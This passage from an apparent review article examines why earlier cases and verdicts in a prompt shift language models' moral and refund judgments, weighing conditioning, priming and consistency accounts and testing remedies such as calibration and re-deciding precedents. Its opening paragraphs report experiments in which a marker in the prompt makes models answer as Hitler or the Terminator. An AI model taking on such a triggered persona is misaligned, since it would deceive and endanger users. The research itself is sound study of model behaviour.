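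In a variation, the researchers mixed the facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers and put a marker around the facts only. When a new question carried the marker, the model answered as Hitler almost every time. Without the marker, it stayed close to the usual assistant. When they put the marker around the assistant's answers instead, the pattern reversed. The model had learned from the prompt which of two speakers answers which questions, so it probably wasn't just counting answers.

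How readily a model took on a character depended on both the model and the character. After the facts about Hitler, GPT-4.1's answers on unrelated matters shifted much less than Llama's. But after a single example, GPT-4.1 answered as the murderous Terminator of the 1984 film in 44% of cases, while Llama did so in only about 30% of cases after 32 examples. After 32 examples with facts about a US president such as Lincoln, 40% to 60% of answers fitted that president.

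Examples can also counteract a character that fine-tuning has installed. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler and then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment score after two rounds of training but only 14% after five. On the conditioning account, longer training makes the character more probable before the prompt begins, so the same examples have less effect.

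Three sets of examples, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, failed completely even with 90 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on old-fashioned bird names had earlier led a model to speak like someone from the 19th century, but putting the same names in a prompt did not. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt can only bring out a coherent character that is common in the training text, and a list of birds doesn't point clearly to one. The difference between famous and obscure characters in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation.

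Verdicts on moral dilemmas probably suggest a particular character less clearly than a biography does, but more clearly than a list of birds. No single famous person is known for the view "never kill one to save five", but many people have argued for it in writing, and a verdict states what the judge believes. A direct test would give a model several trolley verdicts that follow this view, then ask it about lying, punishment or euthanasia. Its answers should shift toward what a strict opponent of killing tends to think if the examples bring out a whole character, and stay the same if the model has only picked up a rule about trolleys.

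## Which explanation fits best: learning from examples, priming or a drive for consistency?

The conditioning, priming and consistency accounts can all explain why an earlier case shifts a later verdict, so a shift alone doesn't show which one is right. They make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes the earlier case or the way the model answers. The table lists the predictions of the simplest version of each account.

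| Change | Conditioning account | Priming account | Consistency account |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Reverse the verdict, keep the facts | Later verdict moves toward the new verdict | Shift stays the same | Later verdict moves toward the new verdict if the model takes it for its own |
| (b) Remove the verdict | Most of the shift disappears | Shift stays the same | Shift disappears |
| (c) Attribute the verdict to someone else | Shift remains if that person seems to judge the way the model is expected to | Shift stays the same | Shift disappears |
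| (d) Add more cases | Shift grows, then levels off | Shift levels off at some unspecified point | Shift may grow, since a contradiction becomes more obvious |
| (e) Let the model reason first | Shift grows if reasoning helps find the rule | Shift shrinks | Shift could grow or shrink |
| (f) Average over the model's own answers | Average doesn't move | Average moves in the direction the first case suggests | Average moves toward the verdict the model usually gives first |

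Adding cases or allowing reasoning does little to show which account fits best, because each account can explain several results. Temkit found that 50 earlier answers about code, comments or meals shifted the next answer no more than five did. All three accounts allow the effect to level off that early. Reasoning strengthened the effect of exemplars in Blandfort and colleagues' triage task but weakened the effect of past verdicts on refund decisions. The conditioning account can explain both results but didn't clearly predict either.

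### Reversing the verdict

In the refund experiments of Yao and colleagues, approval of the new request rose by about 30 to 55 points when the verdicts in the past cases changed from DENY to APPROVE but the facts stayed the same. If the facts had caused the shift by priming, changing the verdicts would have made no difference.

Priming by the word APPROVE could explain these results only if a word primes more strongly when it follows a similar case, because the same word had only about a fifth of the effect after near-copies of a different request. With that addition, the priming account predicts almost the same results as the conditioning account, in which a verdict on a similar case is better evidence about the next one.

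The evidence on moral choices is weaker, because reversing the exemplars in the triage task also changed the group sizes.

### Shifts without any verdict

When the refund cases appeared without their verdicts, they shifted decisions in the opposite direction, which none of the three accounts predicts in its simplest form. Studies that placed material with no verdict before a moral question give priming better support.

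Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used short second-person stories about everyday experiences. A pleasant one might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse a person from their usual duties.

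One test put a story before a moral choice, such as whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim, and linked the two with the word "Later". In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories made the small model Llama 3.2 3B less likely to follow the moral rule, by more than 30 points on average compared with no story. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered this probability in Llama. Unpleasant stories lowered it by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral ones in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from having a story in the prompt, whatever its mood.

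In another test, models judged 500 everyday acts by other people. After unpleasant stories, Qwen3 4B was over 20 points more likely to answer "It's wrong" than with no story, and over 15 points more likely than after neutral stories. The priming account predicts this, since the stories were unrelated to the acts. The shifts were smaller and less regular on 250 long posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, the only large model of the four, showed no significant shift in its judgments of other people in either test.

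The conditioning account can explain these results too. Psychologists have reported that people help others more after smelling cinnamon rolls and less near a noisy lawnmower, though critics question such experiments. If people's moods affect what they write, a language model trained to predict their writing will learn that harsher judgments follow a bad day, and it would reproduce that pattern without having a mood itself. A story that opens with a foul smell may also be more likely to continue with someone behaving badly.

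A researcher could separate the accounts by having a stranger in another city notice the same foul smell. On the conditioning account, the smell should then shift the judgment less, because it would no longer be evidence about the person whose choice or judgment comes next. If the smell simply primes a mood, the shift should be about the same as before.

### Remorse, relief and first-person stories

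*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) includes the emotion in the case description. In one example, the narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable such acts were, from 1 to 7, in 4,678 situations on which people's moral views are divided.

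Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Qwen 3 8B's ratings shifted most, rising 1.21 points with positive emotions and falling 1.15 with negative ones, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less. The researchers also used claims about what someone deserves, such as a narrator expecting dinner from a boyfriend because it is an anniversary or because the narrator cheated on him. In up to 20% of cases, adding emotions reversed which claims a model rated as more reasonable.

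Two emotions did not fit the pattern. Remorse made acts more acceptable and relief made them less acceptable. Priming by mood predicts the opposite, because remorse is unpleasant and relief is pleasant. The result makes more sense if the models responded to what each emotion implies about the narrator, since someone who feels remorse seems to care about having done wrong, and someone who feels relief may be glad to escape a duty.

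This would be an inference about the person being judged, whereas the conditioning account concerns the person judging. The emotion is also part of the case, so using it is not necessarily a mistake. But the study's human annotators did not shift their ratings systematically, which suggests that the models gave the emotion words more weight than people do.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, tested much longer material. Models read negative narratives about subjects such as bullying, betrayal and unfair institutions, then answered questions from a standard multiple-choice test of moral judgment. Average accuracy was 12% to 31% lower than with no narrative, depending on the model. Some of the drop could come from the length of the text.

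Stories about bullying and abandonment mainly made the models more fatalistic and less empathetic, while stories about corruption made them more cynical about institutions. A general bad mood would probably not produce such different effects, but conditioning or priming by particular ideas could. First-person stories also had stronger effects than third-person ones. This fits the conditioning account, because a first-person story gives more evidence about the speaker, but priming could also explain it if first-person stories are more vivid.

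### Verdicts from the user, the assistant or a database

The consistency account applies only if the model treats the earlier verdict as its own. In their delivery experiment, Yao and colleagues tested whether the apparent source of a verdict matters, again with refund and insurance requests. The 34 requests were borderline under the policies of invented organizations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received the same three past cases in a user's message, in an earlier assistant reply, or as the result of a database lookup.

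| Source of the past cases | Verdict effect (points) | Facts effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | +43.4 (28.0 to 58.8) | −27.9 (−40.3 to −10.6) |
| Assistant's reply | +46.3 (33.8 to 58.6) | −32.4 (−46.0 to −19.7) |
| Database lookup | +40.8 (24.2 to 56.6) | −29.4 (−43.9 to −15.8) |

The verdict effect was slightly larger when the cases appeared in the assistant's reply, but the differences could be due to chance. The intervals are consistent with an effect up to 9.5 points larger in the assistant's reply than in the user's message, and up to 15.7 points larger than in the lookup. This experiment therefore suggests that any special tendency of DeepSeek to follow its own verdicts adds little to the effect, which is more than 40 points even when the cases come from other sources.

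The experiment is a limited test of a drive for consistency because the researchers wrote the assistant's reply and listed the cases in it under a heading that attributed them to a database. The assistant was only passing on old decisions, so even a model with a strong drive for consistency would have no decision of its own to follow. A better test would have the assistant's turns decide each past case in the first person, for example "I would deny this request."

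Whether the researchers typed the text or the model generated it matters less. If a model answers "not permissible" in one conversation and a researcher types the same words in the same place in another, with the rest of the text unchanged, the two contexts are identical, and so are the model's probabilities for the next verdict. A model can respond to how a verdict appears in its context, but not to who produced it. In practice, answers the model generated may still have a different effect, because they come with its own phrasing and sometimes its earlier reasoning.

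### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The best evidence for a drive for consistency comes from an experiment on attitudes, not moral verdicts. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. In the original method, people write an essay supporting a view they oppose, and researchers check whether their own view moves toward it. The theory predicts a shift mainly when people believe they chose to write the essay, because people who were ordered to write it can attribute their action to the order.

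The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about the bell curve. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and asked four questions about Putin, such as how good a leader he is. In the first study, with 50 essays of each kind, GPT-4o rated Putin about one standard deviation higher after praising him than after the neutral essay, and about one lower after criticizing him.

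The second study had 900 conversations. In half, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because they already had more of the other. The table gives average ratings in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | Under orders | With a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
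| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Criticism of Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between praise and criticism was 1.8 standard deviations when the model was under orders and 2.3 when it had a choice. The increase was statistically clear and hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and tone, as rated by Claude 3.5. Lehr and colleagues argue that having a choice would make no difference if earlier text merely carried over into later answers, and they conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of human selfhood.

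But about three quarters of the shift also appeared when the model was acting under orders, where dissonance theory predicts little change in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come from a different process. They also note that the effects were much larger than in people, but they measured the effects relative to the spread of the ratings, and one model answering the same questions repeatedly will probably vary less than a group of people.

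The conditioning account can also explain why choice mattered. Suppose that, given a choice, an admirer of Putin would write the essay of praise 90% of the time and a critic who wants to help the researchers would write it 45% of the time. An essay of praise then doubles the odds that its author is an admirer. Under orders, both would write it, so the essay is weak evidence of its author's attitude. A model that infers the author's attitude should therefore shift more when the author had a choice and barely shift under orders. But GPT-4o shifted a lot even under orders. Perhaps the mood of the essay carried over, or GPT-4o failed to discount an essay it had to write.

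### Criticism of the essay study

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times and varied who wrote the essay. The model's ratings of Putin shifted toward the essay's position whether the model had written it or the user had supplied it. This happened in the chat interface, through the API, and when the whole exchange was given as one text that labeled the essay as the model's or the user's. They conclude that the model is sensitive to context in general and that the results can be explained without a sense of self.

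This is good evidence that a model's ratings can shift even when it hasn't written an essay itself. But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choosing which essay to write and being ordered to write one, so their results don't explain why the shift was larger with a choice. They also go too far when they argue that a model can't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. Chat prompts mark whose turn each passage belongs to, and a model can respond to those marks. For example, several small models tested by La Cava and Tagarelli reacted less to a good deed when the prompt attributed it to another person.

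Lehr and colleagues replied in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had described GPT-4o as mimicking human dissonance and had not claimed that it is sentient. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence, so the two groups still disagree about how to explain the effect.

The effect in humans is in doubt. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 labs in 19 countries tested 4,898 people. Those who wrote an essay against their own views changed their attitudes compared with those who wrote a neutral essay, but having more choice about writing it made no significant difference. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails what to conclude and not to conclude*, caution that a study of one method can't refute dissonance theory.

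GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the textbook description of dissonance than these participants did. Its training text may have included many accounts of the classic experiments, in which people who had a choice changed their minds, and GPT-4o may have continued that pattern. This would again be a form of conditioning. Repeating the study with a manipulation that is rare in the psychological literature could test this explanation.

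### What happens on average when the model judges first?

A model's own answers provide the clearest test of whether it is conditioning or has a drive for consistency. Suppose a model condemns the push in Footbridge in 99% of runs and then judges Switch. If it conditions ideally, its Footbridge answers don't change its average verdict on Switch across runs. A drive for consistency would lower its approval of Switch in nearly every run, and so lower the average.

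The existing results don't support a strong drive for consistency. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues and of Li and Ding, models moved, if anything, away from their own earlier verdicts. But the earlier cases also differed in quality, so comparison with them could have hidden some consistency. All three explanations can account for the shift toward random allocation in the moral survey of Hosseini and colleagues, so that survey doesn't show which one fits best.

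Comparing averages would also provide a control for the Putin experiment. A researcher could ask for the ratings after requesting an essay but before the model writes it. An ideal predictor would give the same average rating then as after its own essays, because the essays contain nothing on average that it couldn't already predict from the request. If GPT-4o rated Putin higher only after writing the praise, it would depart from ideal conditioning.

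### Where the conditioning account is too flexible

The conditioning account can explain nearly any result, even a shift in the wrong direction, if its defenders choose the possible judges after seeing the result. For example, when a user's preference for saving the old made GPT-5.2 save the young more often, a defender could say the model inferred that the prompt was testing its resistance to bias.

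If researchers decide in advance who judges whether a case is clear, the account is hard to reconcile with the refund experiments, where DENY verdicts on clearly deniable cases still lowered approval. Its defenders could argue that these cases were less clear to the model than to people, but they would have to show this by having the model judge each case on its own.

There is also a test that doesn't require any list of judges. If one judge gives both verdicts and the order of the cases carries no information, a pair of verdicts must be equally probable in both orders:

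P(no on Footbridge) × P(yes on Switch | no on Footbridge) = P(yes on Switch) × P(no on Footbridge | yes on Switch)

A researcher can measure all four probabilities by asking about each case first alone and then after a written verdict on the other. Suppose a model condemns pushing the man in 60% of runs and approves of pulling the lever in 90%, and a written "not permissible" under Footbridge lowers approval of the lever to 85%. The left side is then 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51, so the last probability must be 0.51 / 0.90, or about 57%. A written "permissible" under Switch should lower condemnation of the push by only about 3 points.

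The formula also applies to two "not permissible" verdicts. Their joint probability is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09, so a written "not permissible" under Switch should raise condemnation of the push to 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%. The unusual verdict on Switch shifts the next one by 30 points, about nine times as much as the usual verdict. These numbers are invented, but the formula fixes the relation between them. If a real model condemned the push in 40% of runs after "permissible" under Switch, it would violate the formula, and no choice of judges could explain the result unless the order or the questions had an influence of their own.

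Like this invented model, people barely change their judgment of Footbridge after approving of Switch, as one would expect if approval of Switch is unsurprising and therefore weak evidence about the judge. But the formula can't explain why the average rating of Switch falls so much after people have judged Footbridge for themselves.

### Rival accounts or different levels of description?

Cummins and colleagues argue that the context window, the text a model can take into account, is a fact about the model and not an alternative to psychological explanations. Earlier text can affect a language model only through the context, so saying that the context caused a shift doesn't explain why it had that particular effect. The conditioning account goes further by describing how the context should affect the verdict. But it doesn't describe the process inside the model that produces this effect,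 which could still resemble priming.

Some versions of the human accounts are close to conditioning. Psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. A model does something similar if it infers from its earlier answers what kind of judge gave them and continues as that judge. Its verdicts within one conversation would then look consistent even though it has no wish to avoid contradictions. Dissonance theory differs because it attributes attitude change to discomfort, which a description of inputs and outputs doesn't include.

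According to *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), dissonance and its rival theories often predict the same behavior in the standard human experiments. The researchers therefore used language models to build simulated people, each following the steps of a particular theory. A minimal version showed no attitude change in any condition. Since GPT-4o did change its ratings in the Putin experiment, such changes may depend on how researchers set up the model and the task. The simulations can clarify what each theory implies, but they don't show which theory describes an ordinary chatbot, because the researchers supplied the steps.

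Explanations from human psychology can also mislead when a model reacts to something that people would ignore, or ignores something that people notice. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few words in 30 moral scenarios. When a man cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him", people rated the act −2.9 on average, where negative numbers mean immoral, and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.9. When the wording was changed to "to shave him", people's average rose to 0.5, but GPT-4o-mini's was still −3.8.

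GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and larger models may read such sentences better. But the result shows why similar behavior in people and models doesn't prove a similar cause. A model could rate Switch lower after Footbridge because both descriptions contain words about killing, whereas a person might be thinking about a principle. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could rewrite Footbridge so that nobody gets hurt but the words stay nearly the same.

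The reversed verdicts in the refund experiments fit learning from examples better than priming by the facts. The mood effects in small models fit both of these explanations. The essay study is compatible with some drive for consistency, though there is little sign that models follow their own verdicts more than other people's. These conclusions come mostly from refunds, everyday judgments and a political essay, so they may not hold for a sequence of trolley cases.

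### A trolley experiment with the same controls

To test these explanations on moral dilemmas, a researcher would first need cases where the model's verdict has room to shift, which Switch does not offer. The researcher could write roughly 40 variations of Footbridge and similar dilemmas, choosing ones where a current model, asked about each alone, approves of the action in 25% to 75% of runs. A different trolley case would then come before each of these test cases.

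| What comes before the test case | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline |
| A neutral story of similar length | The effect of any extra text |
| A trolley case without a verdict | The effect of the facts |
| The same case with "permissible" or "not permissible" as the assistant's answer | The effect of a verdict that looks like the model's own |
| The same case with either verdict from another person | The effect of a verdict that is clearly someone else's |
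| The same case with an answer that the model generates | The average effect of judging first |

With two possible verdicts, there are eight conditions. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points near 50% with the usual 80% probability, each condition needs about 1,570 answers, or roughly 40 per dilemma. That comes to about 12,500 answers for one model, and twice as many if the researcher tests it with and without reasoning. Answers about the same dilemma resemble each other, so adding dilemmas would help more than repeating the same ones. The conditions should run in a mixed order on the same days, so that any change in the serving software affects all of them about equally.

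The prompt should also come in two versions, one saying that the other person usually agrees with the assistant on moral questions and one saying that they usually disagree. If the conditioning account is right, a verdict from the person who disagrees will have less effect, or even shift the model the other way. If the model is copying words, it would shift about as much in both versions. Asking whether the act is wrong, instead of whether it is permissible, would also help check for copying.

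Priming would gain support if the trolley case shifted the next answer about as much without a verdict as with either verdict. To support the consistency account, the assistant's verdicts would have to shift the next answer clearly more than the verdicts of the person who agrees with the assistant, and the model's own answers would have to move its average toward the verdict it usually gives first.

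The conditioning account would pass a demanding test if the written verdicts shifted answers in opposite directions, the model's own answers left the average unchanged, and the verdicts satisfied the formula for both orders. Checking the formula would require extra runs with the two cases in reverse order. If showing a trolley case that the model condemns, without a verdict, made the next act look more acceptable, the result would resemble the refund experiments. All three accounts would then need to add a comparison between cases.

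## When should earlier cases count, and how can unwanted influence be measured and reduced?

An earlier case can shift a later verdict for good reason, because treating like cases alike is a basic demand of fairness and lets people predict what an institution will do. If a game store refunds one customer because an update removed the online co-op mode, the next customer with the same complaint can fairly expect a refund too. Courts in countries such as Britain and the United States follow earlier decisions under a doctrine called stare decisis. A court can also distinguish a precedent by pointing to a difference that makes it inapplicable.

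In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that people compare their verdicts on particular cases with general principles and revise either until the two fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. On this view, someone who approves of pulling the lever in Switch but condemns the push in Footbridge has to find a principle that separates the two acts or give up one of the verdicts. Changing a verdict on Switch after considering Footbridge may therefore be an improvement.

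Order effects are hard to defend by appeal to Rawls's process, because it lets people revise the earlier verdict too, and its result shouldn't depend on which case they read first. Rawls also set aside verdicts that people give hesitantly, and earlier material has the most influence on borderline cases. Consistency can also spread a mistake, because a wrongly recorded approval makes every similar request look approvable.

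### Telling a reason from an accident

A researcher can test whether an earlier case works as a reason by changing details of the prompt and checking which changes affect the verdict. Reordering the same cases should make no difference. Removing the feature that makes the earlier case similar, or correcting its verdict if it was wrong, should remove its influence.

Suppose Steam uses its discretion to refund a player with three hours of play because the game's co-op mode is missing, and a model then approves a refund for a second player with the same complaint. The precedent works as a reason if two conditions hold. The model must still approve the second refund when the earlier case moves from first to last in the list. And when the earlier case is changed so that the player complained only about a slow computer, the model must be no more likely to approve than it is without precedents.

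The Steam request in Yao and colleagues' experiments fails this test because DeepSeek followed three past cases marked APPROVE, even though the written rules excluded at least two of those refunds.

Moral dilemmas have no rulebook for deciding whether a recorded verdict is wrong, so that part of the test depends on a moral view. We can still test whether the order of the cases matters. Lanteri and colleagues found that fewer people approved of Switch after judging Footbridge, but those who judged Switch first had not yet thought about Footbridge. If both groups could reconsider both cases at the end and still disagreed, the difference would be due to order alone.

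### Deciding by precedent on purpose

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents a procedure that deliberately bases new decisions on past ones. Software finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new case. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable, and the decisions in the precedents determine the outcome.

They tested it on content moderation, not moral dilemmas. One task was to predict whether moderators of three Reddit communities would keep or remove a comment. The other was to predict how two groups of people would rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. For comparison, other participants and the same language model (GPT-4 Turbo) decided from written rules. The table shows how many percentage points more often the precedents led to the moderators' or raters' actual answer than the rules did.

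| Whose decisions | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who often see toxic posts but were never targeted | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Raters who often see toxic posts and were targeted | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus moderators | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games moderators | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole moderators | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, but the samples were small. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. The comparison also favors precedents, because a group's past decisions help predict its next ones. The comparison measures agreement with the group, so precedents would score well even if the group's decisions were unfair.

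After reading the past cases, participants also gave a free answer that did not have to follow them. In the four groups where the procedure helped, these free answers were not significantly better than answers based on the rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, only the free answers beat the rules, by 20 points. In most groups, then, the gain came from having to follow the past cases, not just from reading them.

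A model that reads past cases in its prompt and then decides is more like the participants who answered freely. Chen and Zhang could not test this setup with GPT-4 Turbo because the cases did not fit into one prompt. Instead, the model compared the new case with each past case in a separate prompt, so no past case could affect how it read another. Their figures therefore don't show that adding precedents to a prompt improves a model's decisions.

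### A fresh context or a mixed history

If earlier cases shouldn't count, the simplest remedy is to judge each case in a new conversation, which removes their influence completely. Temkit recommends this when a single wrong verdict is costly, and otherwise recommends it at least for the items a model is unsure about. Separate conversations cost more, because providers charge less for text they have already processed. They also exclude any precedents that ought to count.

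Temkit estimates that conversation history would change about 1,500 of 10,000 verdicts, based on the 15.3% of combinations in which the most common answer changed. This is a rough guide to how many changes a fresh context would prevent, because the items were code, comments and meals, the histories were artificial, and the figure includes changes that would have happened by chance.

When fresh contexts are too expensive, Temkit suggests shuffling the items and mixing those likely to get a "yes" with those likely to get a "no". When three small models judged a whole series of alternating good and bad items, the rate of "no" showed no clear trend. But alternating the items moved the average answer further from the baseline than sorting them did, and balanced histories in the main experiment moved answers almost as much as mostly-"no" ones.

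### Subtracting a bias toward one answer

Another remedy leaves the context alone and corrects the model's probabilities afterwards. Zhao and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2021, called contextual calibration. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes the steps. The researcher keeps the instructions and exemplars, replaces the case with "N/A", and records how likely the model is to give each verdict. Each verdict's probability for the real case is then divided by its probability for "N/A":

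P(corrected) ∝ P(verdict | case) / P(verdict | "N/A")

Suppose three exemplars all have the verdict "not permissible". The model gives "permissible" a probability of 20% for the input "N/A" and 40% for the real case. Dividing each verdict's probability for the real case by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 for "permissible" and 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 for "not permissible", so the corrected probability of "permissible" is 2 / (2 + 0.75), or 73%.

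In 2023, Fei and colleagues found that the bias also depends on the subject of the task, and proposed measuring it with random words from that subject instead of "N/A". A later method, batch calibration, uses the model's average answer over all the test cases. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that these methods compare the log-odds of a verdict with a reference point and differ only in how they choose that point. The paper uses batch calibration to locate bias and does not recommend it as a fix for deployed systems.

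Newer papers address other weaknesses of calibration. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a single correction can't account for bias that varies from question to question. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a correction for answers of several tokens, which matters when a model chooses between "permissible" and the longer "not permissible". *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that calibration usually needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't work on free text.

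These corrections work better for arbitrary exemplars than for precedents. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) warns that when exemplars resemble the case to be decided, subtracting the estimated bias can make the model less accurate, because the exemplars are then real evidence and the method removes part of it. If a model answers "not permissible" when the case is just "N/A", it may be copying a word from the exemplars, or it may have inferred that this judge condemns most things. The correction treats both the same way.

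Even for plain copying, the correction can be too weak, as Liu's experiments with animal descriptions showed.

### Re-deciding past cases before showing them

Following a precedent can do harm if the recorded decision is wrong. Yao and colleagues tested a remedy in which a model decides each past case again from its facts alone, and the new decision replaces the stored one. They used 468 invented past cases for six fictional return desks and insurers, and reversed a random quarter of the stored decisions. For each of 34 borderline requests, a keyword search picked the three most similar past cases to show DeepSeek.

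The researchers had planned to count the remedy as a success if it removed at least 70% of the shift toward the errors. They tried four versions, with DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5 as the checker, re-deciding all or only some of the cases separately. The estimated reductions ranged from 31% to 50%, and the interval for each included zero.

The planned score also counted shifts caused by the checker's own mistakes. In an additional analysis, the researchers measured only shifts toward the reversed records, compared with DeepSeek's decisions when all records were correct. The table gives these shifts in percentage points. In the last column, the reversed records were the quarter of cases that the search ranked highest.

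| What DeepSeek received | Random errors | Errors in the top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases as stored | +18.3 | +40.2 |
| The same, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | +10.8 | +39.2 |
| Past cases as stored, majority of four decisions | +17.6 | +43.1 |
| Past cases without decisions | +2.9 | +16.7 |
| Past cases re-decided by a checker (four versions) | −2.0 to +5.9 | +4.9 to +9.8 |
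| No past cases | +7.8 | +18.6 |

By this measure, re-deciding removed most of the shift. Taking a majority vote didn't help, because each vote was based on the same wrong records. The score isn't zero even without past cases, probably because DeepSeek also loses the influence of the correct records. Against random errors, leaving out the decisions worked about as well as re-deciding, but the facts of past cases still shift approval even without the decisions.

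Even when all the records were correct, decisions made with a checker differed from ordinary ones 21.6% to 30.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% when DeepSeek simply decided again. DeepSeek may also have looked better as a checker than it would on real records, because it had already confirmed many of the stored decisions.

Having a model re-decide an earlier case makes most sense when a rule determines the answer. Precedents are most useful where rules leave room for discretion, and there the model's decision is just another opinion. If a hospital's ethics committee had decided a difficult case, replacing its verdict with a model's would remove the judgment that the precedent was meant to provide.

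### When a change of answer isn't a change of judgment

Before trying to reduce an influence, researchers need to know that it changed the model's moral judgment and not just its use of "yes" and "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas, each in a separate conversation. In each dilemma, one course of action sacrifices someone or breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Huang varied whether the prompt asked if the model approved of or opposed a course of action, and whether "yes" or "no" came first.

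A consistent judge who answers "yes" to "do you approve?" answers "no" to "do you oppose?". The table shows how two models departed from this consistency, on a scale where 0 means no bias and −1 and 1 mean maximum bias. Negative values indicate a pull toward "no", toward the option printed last, or toward rejecting what the question proposes.

| Source of bias | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning off |
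|---|---|---|
| Switching which word means endorsement, with "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to the position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Pull toward agreeing with the question, measured with options A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to most questions, whichever course of action that endorsed. Luna looks almost unbiased in the yes-or-no format, but when A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it tended to agree with whatever the question proposed. A bias against the word "yes" probably hid this tendency in the yes-or-no format. An ordinary check that only flips the question would rank Luna among the best models in the study and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

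The same problem can produce a false order effect. Suppose that, without an earlier case, a model says "yes" to "is it permissible?" 60% of the time and to "is it wrong?" 40% of the time. After Footbridge, the rates fall to 45% and 25%. A researcher who asked only the first question would report a 15-point drop in approval, but the answers to the second imply that approval rose from 60% to 75%. Averaged across both questions, approval is still 60%, so the model has become more likely to say "no" without becoming stricter. Blandfort and colleagues' direction-flipped audit reverses which group a cue favors, but reversing the question is a separate control.

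Huang found that reasoning reduced the largest biases in the yes-or-no format but did not remove every kind of bias. For Luna, the pull toward agreement fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting, while the result of the ordinary check hardly changed. A model set to reason may not do so. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls, so studies should report how much reasoning took place as well as the setting.

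Asking for a decision in free text avoids the problem of answer words. Huang did this and had judge models from two different families classify the answers. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. The results also agreed well with separate ratings of how acceptable each course of action was (median correlation 0.87).

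The way a prompt asks for a verdict can change the verdict, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They gave four models posts from r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask who is to blame. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%.

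When the researchers sent only the post, without instructions, 55% of verdicts differed from those given with instructions. The share of verdicts blaming only the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, as the models mostly offered support and practical advice. Some of the change may come from the model that sorted these replies into verdicts, since two people who sorted a sample of them agreed on only 66%. Comforting someone who hasn't asked for a judgment also doesn't necessarily mean that a model would assign blame differently if asked.

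### Noise and close calls

A study also has to repeat its baseline, because some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, small edits such as changing the weather in a post flipped 7.5% of verdicts. But the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of unedited posts across three runs, so on average the edits seem to have had no effect beyond noise. Retelling the post from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above the noise level.

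The models differ in ways the average doesn't show. GPT-4.1 disagreed with itself on only 3.9% of posts but changed 7.3% of its verdicts after small edits, so the edits may have had a real effect on it. DeepSeek V3 disagreed with itself on 13.4% of posts and changed 8.2% of its verdicts after small edits. Each model therefore needs its own baseline, measured the same way as the effect.

Borderline cases need separate figures because both noise and bias are greatest there. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that a model endorses the act:

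p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

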